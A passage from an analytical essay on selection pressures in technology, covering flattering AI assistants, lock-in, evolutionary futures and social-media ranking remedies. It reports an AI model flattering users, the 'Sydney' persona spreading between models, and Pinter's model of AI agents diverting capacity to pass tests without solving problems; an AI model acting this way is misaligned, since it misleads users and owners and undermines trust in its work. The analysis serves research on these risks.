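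Domestication is also less reassuring about misaligned selection than about rebellion. Breeders have complete control over bulldogs, yet many bulldogs struggle to breathe because buyers like flat faces. The title of a 2026 paper by Grant Ramsey and Juncheng Tao, *Selfishness Is Not the Reason Evolutionary AI Is Dangerous*, similarly separates danger from selfishness. The silent calculators are a good example, since they became useless even though no agent was pursuing its own interest.

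Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), also by Boudry, says that everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. Firms control the reproduction of the assistants and agents now in use, so the more urgent task is to find out what those firms are selecting for.

### Four early signs

The experiments and the GPT-4o case suggest four things to watch for, none of which proves harm: a reward that differs from what people say they want, a correlation between the rewarded trait and something people value, rapid copying, and falling variety.

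A firm can check whether its reward departs from users' stated preferences by collecting two measures of the same conversation. It already has the first, such as a thumbs-up or the length of the chat. It can get the second by asking the user some days later whether the advice was good and whether she would want more like it. Here is an invented example with three versions of an assistant.

| Version | Thumbs-up | Glad of the advice a week later |
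|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 60% | 70% |
| Neutral | 66% | 68% |
| Flattering | 75% | 55% |

If the firm keeps the version with the most thumbs-up, it keeps the one that people are least glad of. The firm should compare versions, as in this table, and not only individual conversations, because people may give low ratings to answers about sad subjects and still be grateful for them. In individual conversations, this would look like a conflict between ratings and gratitude even if every version handled the subject equally well.

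Like the campus valuations, the check can raise a false alarm because people give idealised answers and because those who respond differ from those who don't. Asking about something concrete helps, such as whether the user sent the angry email that the assistant helped write. The check can also miss a problem, since a user who never finds out that the advice was wrong may still be glad of it.

To look for correlated traits, a firm needs many variants of its product before it starts selecting among them, with measurements of traits it doesn't plan to reward. In the neutral runs of the arithmetic market, which provide this kind of data, accuracy rose by about 0.4 percentage points for each extra token. From that figure alone, we would have predicted that accuracy would rise by 52 points in the accuracy market, where it rose by 57, and fall by 59 points in the brevity market, where it fell by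 27. The predicted fall was too large, partly because accuracy started at 37% and couldn't fall by more than 37 points. But the direction was right, and someone with this estimate could have known before the market opened that rewarding brevity would reduce accuracy.

False alarms are likely if the firm measures many traits. With 40 unrelated traits and the usual 5% threshold, about two will appear correlated with the reward by chance. Variants that descend from the same ancestor also share many features simply because they inherited them, so a thousand related prompts may contain much less evidence than a thousand independent ones. The best check is to change one trait on purpose and see whether the other changes. If an engineer can shorten the answers without making them worse, the firm can probably avoid the problem with a better prompt.

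Rapid copying matters because it determines how long anyone has to respond. Meta took about two years to answer TikTok with Reels. In the brevity market, about a tenth of the agents were new every round, compared with under 4% in the accuracy market. To measure this in real products, somebody has to record which variant came from which. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose that developers of powerful agents keep such records for prompts, memories, tools and the small add-ons that adapt a model to a task. They would also assess whether a system can do five things:

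- create new copies of itself
- pass on its prompts, memories or tools to later versions
- change what it passes on
- gain or lose from rewards such as ratings, sales or survival
- reach the outside world, for example through a browser or a cloud account.

This list would help to identify a system that could move from the breeder scenario to the ecosystem scenario. But most useful AI agents already do some of these things, so a regulator who treated every item as a warning would flag most of them. Good changes also spread quickly. A security fix should reach everybody within days, and a firm's decision to update its model may give millions of people the new version at once. The important questions are whether a variant spreads faster *because* of some trait, and whether it spreads faster than anyone can check it.

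Variety can fall because one kind of variant is displacing the others, which leaves fewer alternatives to go back to. Detecting this requires data on each lineage's share of use over time. These shares can be summarized as the *effective number* of lineages, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares. Ten lineages with equal shares have an effective number of 10, while two lineages with shares of 93% and 7% have an effective number of about 1.15. In the brevity market, the leading lineage ended with 93% of agents on average, compared with 47% in the accuracy market and 32% in the neutral runs.

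Falling variety is probably the sign that gives the most false alarms. The neutral runs lost about 13 of their 20 founding prompts through luck alone, and the accuracy market, which worked well, lost about 15. Counting lost prompts alone could hardly have distinguished a useful market from no market. The brevity market stood out only when compared with the neutral runs. Variety may also fall because everyone has found the best solution, as when every firm adopts the same secure way of storing passwords.

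Counting only prompts can also hide a loss of variety. All 20 agents ran on the same model, so they shared its weaknesses however much their instructions differed. Many real assistants with different names and personalities also run on models from the same few firms. An investigator should therefore count models, prompts and products separately, because a market with hundreds of products may depend on only three or four models.

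## Judging whether a harmful pressure will correct itself

A firm or regulator that sees early signs of a harmful pressure can act now or wait to see if it goes away. Waiting sometimes works. For example, OpenAI withdrew its flattering model within days. But Facebook gave angry reactions extra weight for about three years, and people have used the same keyboard layout for about 150 years. To decide whether to wait, the firm or regulator needs to know which forces work against the harmful trait, which ones protect it, and how fast each acts.

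### Forces that correct a harmful pressure

Users can adapt to a harmful product or leave it. This works best when they feel the harm soon and can trace it to the product. The pushiest companion apps made people more inclined to quit, probably because a guilt trip is easy to notice. Users have much less reason to complain about a slightly flattering assistant. Societies adapt too, by developing what *Gradual Disempowerment* calls cultural "antibodies", but this has taken decades for spam, online radicalisation and video game addiction.

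Rivals can also offer something better, as they do with running shoes. But when buyers can't judge quality, don't bear the harm themselves or can't leave, rivals may gain more by copying the harmful trait than by removing it.

Finally, groups with harmful practices can do worse than other groups. Vallinder, in *Longtermism and Cultural Evolution*, lists five ways this can happen, taken from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich: successful groups win wars, survive disasters, attract migrants, have more children, or impress outsiders who then imitate them. This can happen even if nobody understands what is wrong with the harmful practice. But the process is slow. By one estimate that Vallinder cites, the number of Christians grew from 1,000 in AD 40 to 34 million in AD 350, partly because Christians cared for one another during plagues. Growth of 40% a decade is very fast for a religion, but it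 still took three centuries. Companies can copy a competitor's technology much faster, as Meta did with TikTok's feed in about two years.

### Forces that entrench it

Network effects make a product more valuable to each user as others join, and they can hold people in a product market trap.

Sunk investment is money, training or effort that nobody can get back. It protects old designs because their revenue only has to cover running costs, while revenue from a new design also has to cover construction. Suppose an old system costs $2 per user a year to run, and a better one would cost $1 to run and $5 to build. The new system would take five years to recover its construction cost, and a firm that expects the market to change before then will keep the old one.

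People's values can also change to fit whichever technology won. Vallinder describes evidence that farming made people more accepting of hierarchy, and that societies that relied heavily on the plough, which takes a lot of strength to use, still have more unequal gender norms today. If endless video changes people's tastes in the same way, a survey in twenty years might find that everyone is happy with it. We couldn't tell from that survey alone whether the product had improved or people had come to want less from it. A record of what people value now would help us tell the difference.

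### Keyboards and the evidence for lock-in

Economists have argued for decades about what counts as real entrenchment, and their favourite example is the typewriter. In "Clio and the Economics of QWERTY" (1985), the economic historian Paul David traced the QWERTY layout to machines of the 1870s whose type bars jammed easily. The layout remained after the jamming stopped. Typists learned QWERTY because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought those machines because typists knew the layout. August Dvorak patented a rival layout in 1936, and David cited US Navy experiments in which retraining typists on it paid for itself within ten days of full-time work.

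W. Brian Arthur showed in a 1989 model how small accidents can decide such a contest. In a version with invented numbers, engineers prefer product A by 10 points, artists prefer product B by 10 points, and every existing user adds 1 point to a product's value for the next buyer. Buyers arrive one at a time and are equally likely to be engineers or artists. At first they all buy their favourite, so each purchase is equally likely to raise or lower A's lead. Once A leads by 11, artists buy it too, and B never gets another customer. On average, it takes 121 purchases for one product to lock in the market. If most later buyers are artists, the market may be stuck with the product that fewer of them prefer.

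Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed the keyboard story in "The Fable of the Keys" (1990). They found the Navy study badly documented and thought Dvorak, who had a financial interest in the result, had probably been involved in it. In a 1956 government study, ten typists who switched to the Dvorak layout needed more than 25 days of practice, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed. After that, typists who got the same extra training on QWERTY improved more. Supporters of the Dvorak layout have accused the 1956 study's author of bias too, so perhaps the safest conclusion is that any advantage of the layout is small.

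In a later paper, Liebowitz and Margolis separated harmless accidents from real failures. Chance may settle a choice between two equally good options, such as driving on the left or on the right. People may also regret a choice that made sense when they made it, though switching would now cost more than it gained. Liebowitz and Margolis call an outcome a market failure only if people could have done better with what they knew at the time. They think this is rare, because the owner of a better product can profit by paying early users to switch. They also compared software sales with magazine reviews and found that the better-reviewed programs tended to win quickly, as when Excel overtook Lotus 1-2-3. David answered that history can determine which technology wins even if no one can prove the result was inefficient.

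Liebowitz and Margolis set a high standard, but a useful one for anyone who says that a harmful design won't go away by itself. Persistence isn't enough. Good evidence of entrenchment would include:

- independent tests in which people do better with an available alternative
- an estimate that the gain from switching is larger than its cost, including retraining
- people who refuse to switch alone but would switch if others did
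- market shares that barely move after a rival becomes clearly better

Social media gives mixed results on this list. MySpace had strong network effects and still lost to Facebook, and TikTok grew quickly despite Meta's billions of users, so individual firms are not locked in. The short-video format has been much more durable. It outlived Vine and spread to nearly every large platform. A regulator who looked only at firms would see a competitive market and might conclude that the harm will correct itself.

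The campus valuations of TikTok fit the third item. Liebowitz and Margolis would presumably ask why nobody makes money by organising a joint departure. One answer is that the better alternative is no product at all, which is hard to sell. Some of the campus researchers founded a company, Nomo, to help people take breaks together, and it is a small test of this answer. If Nomo grew large, we would have good reason to expect markets to fix at least some traps.

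### Futures that nobody chose

Over centuries, entrenched practices can add up to a society that nobody wanted. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* defines an *evolutionary future* as one in which, because of competition, "the world develops in a direction that almost no one would have chosen". Such a future need not be bad. The definition excludes compromises that the leading actors would have accepted, and competition that somebody set up on purpose, such as elections.

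Assadi's main historical example is farming. Farmers got more food from the same land than hunter-gatherers did, so their populations grew larger and they tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming themselves. Yet early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease than hunter-gatherers. Jared Diamond called farming "the worst mistake in the history of the human race", but Assadi replies that it wasn't a mistake, since nobody chose it for humanity.

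We can't ask the foragers, so the claim that they would have refused is a guess, though a reasonable one. The example also shows that an unchosen change is not necessarily a bad one. Farming probably made many generations less healthy, but Assadi notes that most people alive today are richer and live longer than nearly everyone before them, and it is hard to see how that could have happened without farming. If this counts as a correction, it took about ten thousand years.

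Assadi describes three conditions, any of which could in principle prevent an evolutionary future:

- **World government.** A single government could ban practices that bring an advantage but that people don't want.
- **Strong multilateral coordination.** Separate actors could agree to restrain themselves. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, limited the number of licences, drew lots for numbered fishing spots and moved one spot along each day. They enforced the rules without any outside power.
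- **Strong defensive advantage.** A group that is safe from its competitors can ignore them. Hunter-gatherers on the Andaman Islands could keep their way of life as long as farmers had no ships that could reach them.

### A lower bound on the probability

If an evolutionary future is certain when all three conditions fail, its probability is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

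Assadi doesn't argue for particular numbers. If someone chooses 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, the product is 0.21, so she should put the chance of an evolutionary future at 21% or more. That figure assumes that humanity survives and keeps control of its AI systems. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that this assumption is false, the minimum drops to about 19%.

Assadi concludes that only someone with a specific set of highly confident beliefs can dismiss the possibility. The confidence required is a little lower than this suggests, since a person who is 79% sure of each condition, even if the earlier ones fail, gets a bound below 1% (0.21 × 0.21 × 0.21). But 79% may be hard to justify at every step, because if countries distrust each other too much to form a world government, the same distrust will probably prevent strong treaties.

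The assumption of certainty is more doubtful. Assadi finds it hard to see how an evolutionary future could be avoided if none of the three conditions holds, but his paper gives some reasons to think it could be. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although he considers nuclear power generally safer and thinks those countries would be more competitive if they relaxed the rules. Some constitutions and religious practices have lasted for centuries without any obvious competitive advantage. Competition may be too weak to remove them. It may also happen to favour something people would have chosen anyway.

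Assadi answers that competition may be weak only for now. Most people live well above subsistence, so they can tolerate some inefficiency. Technology also changes so fast that conditions shift before selection is complete. If growth and invention eventually slow down, both protections could disappear. This forecast is plausible, but it concerns the distant future, so the assumption remains uncertain.

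We can replace the assumption with two more guesses: an evolutionary future has a 50% chance if all three conditions fail, and a 10% chance if at least one holds, because a world government might collapse or might not try to prevent it. The total is 0.5 × 0.21 + 0.1 × 0.79, or about 18%. This is an estimate, not a lower bound. All five numbers are guesses, so the calculation is mainly useful for finding which ones two people disagree about.

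### Bostrom's case against optimism

Some people may expect evolution to keep producing good results because it has produced minds, language and science, and because the last few centuries brought longer lives and higher incomes. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) calls this belief the "Panglossian view", after the optimist in Voltaire's *Candide*, and gives two objections to it.

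Life on Earth may have survived this long by luck. If life died out early on 99.9% of the planets where it began, anyone able to ask about the odds of survival would still live on one of the other planets and see a long history of success. Our own survival is therefore weak evidence about those odds.

The other is that the things we value may stop being useful in competition. Bostrom imagines a time when people can copy human minds onto computers. These copies compete for work and buy more and more of their mental functions from specialists, because doing their own arithmetic or planning is less efficient. The result may be a rich and complex economy with nobody conscious in it. In a second scenario, the workers are still conscious but have lost play, art and friendship, because non-stop drudgery earns more.

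Bostrom thinks we find such outcomes hard to believe because we live in an unusual period. Average income has risen because the economy has grown faster than the population. The population grows slowly because most people don't try to have as many children as possible. A mind on a computer could copy itself almost instantly. If such a population doubled every month, it would be about 4,000 times as large after a year, and no economy could grow that fast. Income per mind would fall towards subsistence unless someone limited copying.

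He gives three reasons not to rely on art and play surviving as signals of ability, like a peacock's tail. Future minds may not need sexual display, an auditor could check their abilities using fewer resources, and some signals that take great effort or risk, such as gang violence, are worth nothing in themselves.

Bostrom says we should be agnostic about whether selection will favour these scenarios, because we have no strong reason to assume that it will or that it won't. That seems right as an objection to complacency. If selection does favour them, he thinks people could avoid disaster only by controlling their own evolution, which would require a *singleton*, a world order with one decision-maker at the top. This requirement is close to Assadi's first condition, although a singleton need not be a government.

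### Hanson's worry about too little selection

The economist Robin Hanson thinks the more urgent problem is too little variety and selection among cultures. In *Our Big Oops*, on Overcoming Bias, he argues that culture needs both in order to keep up with changes in its environment. Three hundred years ago there were hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, and war, famine and disease quickly removed the ones that went wrong. They have since merged into a few hundred national cultures and then, in his view, into a single culture that elites share across the world. Cultures hardly ever die now, so harmful norms can drift a long way before anything stops them.

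Hanson's main evidence is falling birth rates. He expects the world's population and economy to peak and then decline, after which small religious groups such as the Amish, who double in number about every twenty years, would take over within a few centuries. At that rate, a group grows about a thousandfold in 200 years. But Vallinder cites a later assessment that found growth may be slowing in some of these groups. If the doubling time rose to forty years, a group would grow only 32-fold over the same 200 years.

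Hanson's standard is also open to question, because he judges norms by how many descendants people leave, and small families suit many parents. He answers that anyone who wants to achieve something through a long line of descendants needs that line to survive. This is fair, but people also pass on their values by teaching other people's children. He may also overstate how much cultural variety has been lost, since a world with one shared elite culture still contains large disagreements about religion, family and politics.

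Hanson and Assadi disagree less than they seem to, because selection can be strong at one level and weak at another. Hanson says that technology and business practices are still evolving at record speed. A firm can test a new feed in three weeks, but a society may need a generation to see what the feed does to friendship or family life. Overcoming Bias' *Humanity's Sports Car Has Broken Steering* similarly argues that feedback comes much faster for a new way of fishing than for a new norm about marriage. If a design's effects take twenty years to appear and firms replace the design every two years, they will have gone through ten versions before anyone has the evidence. This makes self-correction harder, because harmful products can spread quickly, while the failure of harmed communities, which might once have stopped them, now has little effect.

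Hanson offers no attractive solution. More war, poverty and disease would strengthen selection, and breaking up the world into small isolated groups might too, but he admits that all of these would do severe harm.

### Vallinder's case for keeping variety

Vallinder also wants variety and competition, on the more modest grounds that people are bad at designing institutions from scratch. Much of what works came from generations of trial and error that nobody fully understood. In 1860, European explorers ran out of food in the interior of Australia and copied the local people's nardoo bread. They ground the seeds and baked the flour but missed the steps that make the plant digestible and remove a mild poison. They grew weaker as they ate it, and some died of starvation.

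In an experiment that Vallinder describes, participants worked on a difficult task in ten successive "generations" of five people. Those who could learn from all five people in the previous generation did much better than those who could learn from only one. Having more people to learn from helps because the best performer is more likely to be among them, and because learners can combine ideas.

He advises against making any set of values or institutions permanent too early, even one chosen democratically. Most people now reject some of the values of every earlier period, and future generations will probably reject some of ours. This makes Assadi's first condition look less attractive, because a world government could stop harmful competition but could also make its own mistakes permanent. Vallinder thinks even a democratic world government might leave too little room for alternatives.

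But variety alone won't correct a harmful pressure. The three feeds in the earlier calculation were varied, and average value still fell because the worst one grew fastest. Vallinder says that selection must also guide people towards better arrangements. He discusses free speech, relatively free migration, and rules that stop any one country from dominating the others. Migration is the most direct of these, because it lets people leave a place that harms them. It helps less against a global app, which is also available in the place they move to.

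### Culture's dependence on people

According to *Gradual Disempowerment*, culture has stayed roughly favourable to people because only people could create ideas, pass them on and act on them. Useful practices spread because they helped their communities prosper, and an ideology could become only so destructive before it ran out of healthy people to support it. This protection was always crude and did not prevent genocides, for instance.

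The paper warns that AI systems could remove the limit. If they write, recommend and respond to much of what people read, an idea can spread because AI systems reproduce it easily, regardless of its effect on people. The paper's early example is "Sydney", the moody and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. Developers trained later models on text that included news stories and posts about Sydney, and users could then bring out similar behaviour in other firms' models with a few lines of prompting.

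The harm from Sydney was small, according to the paper, and developers now usually adjust their products to prevent such behaviour. The example shows a pattern spreading between AI systems, but it also shows people noticing and responding. The larger danger the paper describes would require AI systems to keep a harmful idea going after people had turned against it. This has not happened on any large scale, but if it did, the failure of harmed communities would no longer reliably correct it.

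### How far prices restrain misaligned AI

Market prices are another possible restraint. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models firms that give computing capacity to AI agents. Each agent splits its capacity between useful work (*a*) and an unauthorised task (*b*), such as passing a test without solving the problem behind it. It cares about the firm's profit and also about its score on the unauthorised task, which is worth nothing to the owner. It stops diverting capacity when

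mγY/a = ψ/(b₀ + b)

The left side is the business value of one more unit of useful work. Y is output, γ measures how strongly output depends on useful AI work, and m is the share of profit people can expect to keep after possible losses. The right side is what the agent gains from diverting one more unit. ψ measures how much weight the agent gives the score, and b₀ sets how quickly that gain shrinks as diversion increases.

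If all agents divert more, less useful AI work remains. Firms then want fewer workers, wages fall, and each remaining unit of useful work becomes more profitable, which gives the agents a reason to stop. In Pinter's main illustration (γ = 0.2 and a labour exponent of 0.4), halving useful capacity raises the value of the last unit by 74% if the risk of loss stays the same. It would rise by 59% even if wages didn't change, so most of the restraint in this example comes from scarcity within the firm and the rest from falling wages.

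But diversion also raises the chance of a common loss that destroys part of everyone's output, as when agents damage a system that many firms share. The loss cuts profits but doesn't affect the agent's score, so a higher risk makes useful work less attractive to the agent. If this effect is strong enough, the same economy can settle in very different states. In Pinter's illustration, agents divert about 3% of capacity in the best state and 87% in the worst. His risk formula gives a chance of common loss of about 14% in the best state and 99% in the worst. An economy in the worst state does not tend to return to the best one by itself.

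Pinter asked four AI models, three times each, to estimate realistic values. Their central estimates implied a single state, with 1% to 7% of capacity diverted and a 0.1% to 1.3% chance of a common loss. This is weak evidence because the estimates were guesses, and Pinter points out that low diversion was largely the models' own assumption. Two of the models' 36 scenarios had loss probabilities of about 68% and 83%.

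The model also keeps the agents' goals fixed, so it can't show whether competition would select for worse goals. And it covers a kind of harm that markets can restrain relatively well, because an agent that games a test wastes capacity its owner has paid for. But when a feed keeps someone awake until two in the morning, its owner earns more from the extra viewing, so market incentives encourage the harm.

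## Choosing a counter-measure and the time to apply it

Suppose a regulator penalises endless video in the earlier example of three feeds, and some people go back to their friends' posts as a result. The growth factors were 1.0 for the date-ordered feed, 1.2 for friends' posts ranked by engagement and 1.5 for video. With the penalty, they become 1.2, 1.2 and 1.0. Average growth is still 1.16, but the covariance between growth and value rises from −0.364 to +0.136, so selection raises the average value by 0.12 in one period.

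If the firms go on imitating each other's worst habits, so that every feed loses 0.2 points per period, the average still falls by 0.08 in the first period despite the penalty, and by more in later ones. The penalty helps by shrinking the video feed. Once that feed has gone, the other two grow at the same rate and selection no longer changes the average. The penalty can therefore add at most 0.85 points in total, which imitation cancels in a little over four periods. A remedy therefore has to deal with both terms of the Price equation: which designs grow, and how firms and producers change the designs they keep.

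The table compares the main proposals. Its third column matters because a firm that bears a large cost alone will fall behind its rivals, so a costly remedy usually has to apply to every competing firm.

| Remedy | What it changes | Cost to a firm that acts alone | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking by stated preference | Which posts spread | Probably some engagement | Calmer feeds in one small study |
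| Ranking by agreement across political sides | Which posts spread and, in time, what people write | A little time on some platforms, none on others | Slightly less polarisation in a six-month trial |
| Feeds that users choose | Which posts spread, for those who switch | Little, if few people switch | Tools exist, but users who switch are unusual |
| Limits on design | Which features firms can copy | Time, and perhaps users | Voluntary time limits reduce use |
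| Taxes | How fast platforms grow | None, if rivals pay too | Valuations only |
| Age limits | Who may have an account | Young users, now and later | Fewer accounts in Australia, but only slightly less use |
| Joint exit | Whether people lose their friends by leaving | The whole group's time | Valuations only |

### Ranking by agreement, and Community Notes

When Milli and colleagues rebuilt Twitter feeds from users' stated preferences, the feeds became calmer but leaned more towards each user's own side. *Bridging* is meant to avoid this by favouring posts that win approval from people on different sides.

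The largest system of this kind is Community Notes on X. Volunteers write short corrections to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate them. The software predicts each rating as

μ + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n

where μ is the average rating and i_u is how generous the rater is. The product f_u f_n is large when the rater and the note are on the same side, which the software infers from who has agreed with whom in the past. The remaining term, i_n, is how helpful people find the note whatever their side, and X normally shows a note only if i_n reaches about 0.4.

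In a simplified, invented example, 90% of 150 left-wing raters and 10% of 50 right-wing raters like note A, while 60% of each group like note B. In a simple vote, A wins by 70% to 60%. If each side counts equally, B wins by 60% to 50%, because A's popularity with the larger group no longer outweighs its unpopularity with the smaller one.

Notes seem to reduce resharing once they appear, but they may not reduce overall engagement with misleading posts. Stefan Wojcik and colleagues at Twitter reported in 2022 that people who saw a note were less likely to reshare the post. Isaac Slaughter and colleagues (2025) found that reposts fell by nearly half once a note appeared. But Yuwei Chuai and colleagues (2024) found no clear drop in overall engagement with misleading posts after X introduced the notes widely, probably because most notes appear after most of the resharing has happened. Some accurate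 notes will also never appear, because the two sides won't agree on them if the subject is divisive enough.

Community Notes corrects individual posts but does not change how ordinary posts are ranked. Other researchers have used bridging to reorder whole discussions. *Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity Significantly Increases Perceived Respect* (2024) found that readers rated the reordered comments as more respectful, trustworthy and interesting, though it says earlier uses of bridging on X and the discussion site Polis had "varying success".

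### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

The longest field test of alternative ranking rules comes from Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. They held a competition for new rules, chose three of the entries and added two of their own. A browser extension then applied the rules to Facebook, Reddit and X at the same time, from September 2024 to February 2025. The final sample had 9,386 American adults, of whom 2,729 kept the platforms' normal ranking. The rest each got one of five rules:

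- *Uprank Bridging* raised posts and comments that Google's classifiers scored highly for qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* did the same and also lowered insults, attacks on people's identity and moral outrage.
- *Challenging Stereotypes* replaced political posts with ones in which liberals held conservative views or the reverse.
- *Diverse Approval* replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both average Republicans and average Democrats to value.
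- *Add News* inserted news from 95 credible outlets with a range of politics, up to 15% of the feed.

Across all five rules, affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other shrank by about 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale, partly because people felt cooler towards their own party. Stray and colleagues equate this with two and a half years of the national trend. By the measure Allcott and colleagues used for the 2020 experiments, 0.027 standard deviations equals only about 1.3 years. The effect is small either way, and similar to the 2.1 degrees from the shorter reranking experiment on X.

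The firms also lost little user time. People spent 22 fewer seconds a day on Facebook and 12 fewer on Reddit, but 19 more on X. So at least one platform could apparently have had both less polarisation and more use. Similarly, removing the extra weight Facebook gave to angry reactions didn't reduce activity. A harmful ranking rule may survive because nobody has looked for a better one, and in that case a firm can fix it alone.

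However, users' reported experience of the platforms worsened by 0.038 standard deviations. *Add News* reduced polarisation by 0.044 but worsened experience by 0.068, one of the two largest drops. *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* reduced polarisation by almost as much (0.042) without significantly worsening experience, so it seems the best candidate of the five. There were no significant effects on wellbeing, empathy for the other side, support for partisan violence or even knowledge of the news.

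The trial may understate or overstate what a platform-wide change would do. The extension worked only on desktop computers, and most people use social media on their phones. As in the earlier trials on individuals, writers had no reason to adapt. Stray and colleagues expect a platform-wide change to do more, since people influence one another and producers would start writing for the new rule. But producers might also learn to imitate compassion to score well on the classifier, as publishers once learned to attract long comments. The last survey received only 3,739 responses, though 17,095 people had installed the extension. The groups dropped out at similar rates, which makes bias less likely, but people willing to keep such an extension for months may not be typical.

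### When simulated remedies help little

Researchers can try more drastic changes on simulated platforms. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, gave 500 simulated users personalities based on a survey of American voters. A language model decided what each user posted and reposted, and whom they followed, over 10,000 steps. Every feed had ten posts, five from accounts the user followed and five popular ones from other accounts.

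Three familiar problems appeared. About 92% of follower ties joined people on the same political side. The most popular tenth of users had 75–80% of all followers. And more partisan users had slightly more followers, though the correlation was only 0.11. Larooij and Törnberg then tested six remedies in extreme forms:

| Remedy | Result |
|---|---|
| Show strangers' posts in date order | Much less inequality, but a stronger link between partisanship and influence |
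| Favour posts with few reposts | Somewhat less inequality, no change in the other problems |
| Favour posts from the other side | Little change |
| Favour empathetic and well-reasoned posts | A weaker link between partisanship and influence, same-side ties down to about 87%, slightly more inequality |
| Hide follower and repost counts | Little change, except that users followed and reposted more |
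| Hide biographies | Little change |

The date-ordered feed reduced the largest following from about 203 users to 56. It may have helped partisans because extreme posts stand out more among ordinary ones.

Larooij and Törnberg conclude that the problems may come from the way networks grow when people share whatever provokes them, even without an algorithm that maximises engagement. Their basic platform doesn't quite show this, because half of each feed consisted of popular posts. The date-ordered version is better evidence, because the political separation remained after those posts were no longer favoured. I think they go too far in calling their results an upper limit on what the remedies could do. The simulated users gained nothing from attention, so the simulation leaves out what happens when a party or publisher changes its habits to suit a new rule. Language models may also exaggerate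 how partisan people are. Larooij and Törnberg themselves offer the results as a starting point.

A later simulation had more encouraging results on the narrower question of how to promote verified news. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), which has a co-author at Meta, showed real posts to 13,835 simulated users and tested three methods. All three increased engagement with news, and moving news to the top of the feed worked best. Adding news had a similar effect in a study with people. But in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, adding news didn't increase people's knowledge of it, so engagement with news is a poor measure of learning.

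### Choice and design

Another proposal is to let users pick the ranking rule. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) describes a tool that lets people reorder their feeds by 78 values, including wisdom and usefulness. Mastodon, a non-profit network, lets users adjust its recommendations, and large platforms in the EU must already offer a feed that doesn't use profiling.

Letting users choose accommodates their differences, but it mostly helps those who make a choice, and the users who had picked X's chronological feed were not typical. A different default would reach nearly everyone and still let people switch back. For example, Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that apps send fewer notifications by default and let users turn on more.

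They also want regulators to look at features that make life worse for people *without* an account. For example, TikTok hides comments from them, and X hides full threads. Such features seem a good target for a rule, because it would leave the app as enjoyable as before for its users, and a regulator can check whether a comment section is visible far more easily than whether an algorithm causes envy.

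A ban on autoplay or endless scrolling is hard to design because firms can copy a banned feature in a slightly different form. A regulator may do better to set a goal, such as sessions that end when users intended, and measure whether firms meet it. But measuring this requires asking users, and firms will then compete to get favorable answers.

### Taxes, joint exit and competition

A tax could correct for the harm that users do to non-users. Bursztyn and colleagues argue from the campus data that even a tax high enough to drive everyone off the platform would leave students better off on average. They don't recommend such a tax, because many students value the apps. A smaller tax might drive away mostly people who feel pressured to use the platform, and their departure would reduce the pressure on others.

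The size of the tax seems to matter a great deal. A typical TikTok user wanted $55 to leave for four weeks while others stayed, and $39 when others were asked to leave too. A $45 tax would therefore not make her leave first, but it might keep her away once enough others had gone. This example treats an average as if it were one person, so it is only an illustration. Users who stay would also have fewer friends on the app, and firms could cancel the tax's effect by paying people to keep using it. Bursztyn and colleagues leave open whether the tax should depend on hours of use or differ between platforms.

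People can also leave social media together without a tax. Nomo, the start-up from the campus study, works with retailers and other firms to organise shared time away from it. Students could agree to stay off it on certain evenings. Such arrangements are cheap and easy to end, but each member gains by going back early, and Bursztyn and colleagues say it is an open question whether many people will adopt them.

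More competition may not help. When non-users suffer from being left out, a platform can become large for reasons that benefit nobody, so breaking it up would sacrifice less value than in an ordinary market. But three smaller platforms could each make people feel left out, and a student might need accounts on all of them. More rivals could also increase the pressure to use addictive designs to win users' time. According to Bursztyn and colleagues, a competition authority would have to know how much users gain from each other, how much non-users lose, and which platforms people treat as substitutes.

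Making platforms work together looks more promising to me than breaking them up, because people could leave an app and still reach their friends on it. The ACCESS Act, introduced in the US Senate in May 2025, would require this. Earlier versions had support from both parties but failed.

### Australia's age limit

Australia has gone furthest. Since 10 December 2025, it has required large platforms to take reasonable steps to stop people under 16 from holding accounts. The law covers ten platforms, including TikTok, Instagram, YouTube and X, and makes the firms responsible for compliance rather than children or parents.

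The firms have removed many accounts, including 1,536,000 from Facebook and Instagram, according to The Straits Times' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* (2026). But one child can have several accounts and open new ones, so surveys of children are more informative. The regulator is following more than 4,000 children and families for two years, and the eSafety Commissioner's *Early insights from eSafety’s comprehensive evaluation project* gives the results for March 2026, three months after the ban began. The table combines these results with further figures from the same evaluation, reported in Khaama Press' *Kids Are Getting Around Australia’s Social Media Ban* and Insights' *Ten Months Logged Out?*.

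| Measure | Before | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Children with an account | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Children using social media, with or without an account | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Children using messaging apps daily | 40.5% | 52.3% |
| Parents unaware of their child's recent use | 23.3% | 33.3% |

The share of children with an account fell by about a fifth, but the share using social media at all fell by only a twentieth. Of the children who still had an account, roughly half reported that they had never faced an age check on that platform. The evaluation also found "little to no change" in what children did offline, as Internet Retailing notes. A separate University of Newcastle study of 408 young people, published in *The BMJ*, found that more than 85% of under-16s were still on restricted platforms and that there was not enough evidence of any substantial early effect.

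These figures compare a single country over time, so they can't show that the law caused every change. For example, children also send more messages as they get older. None of the figures measures mental health, which was the law's main purpose. *Tracking mental health and cognitive changes* (Bilston, Brown and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to follow adolescents' mental health over four rounds of surveys. In another paper, Bilston's group notes that reviews have found only small associations between social media and adolescent mental health.

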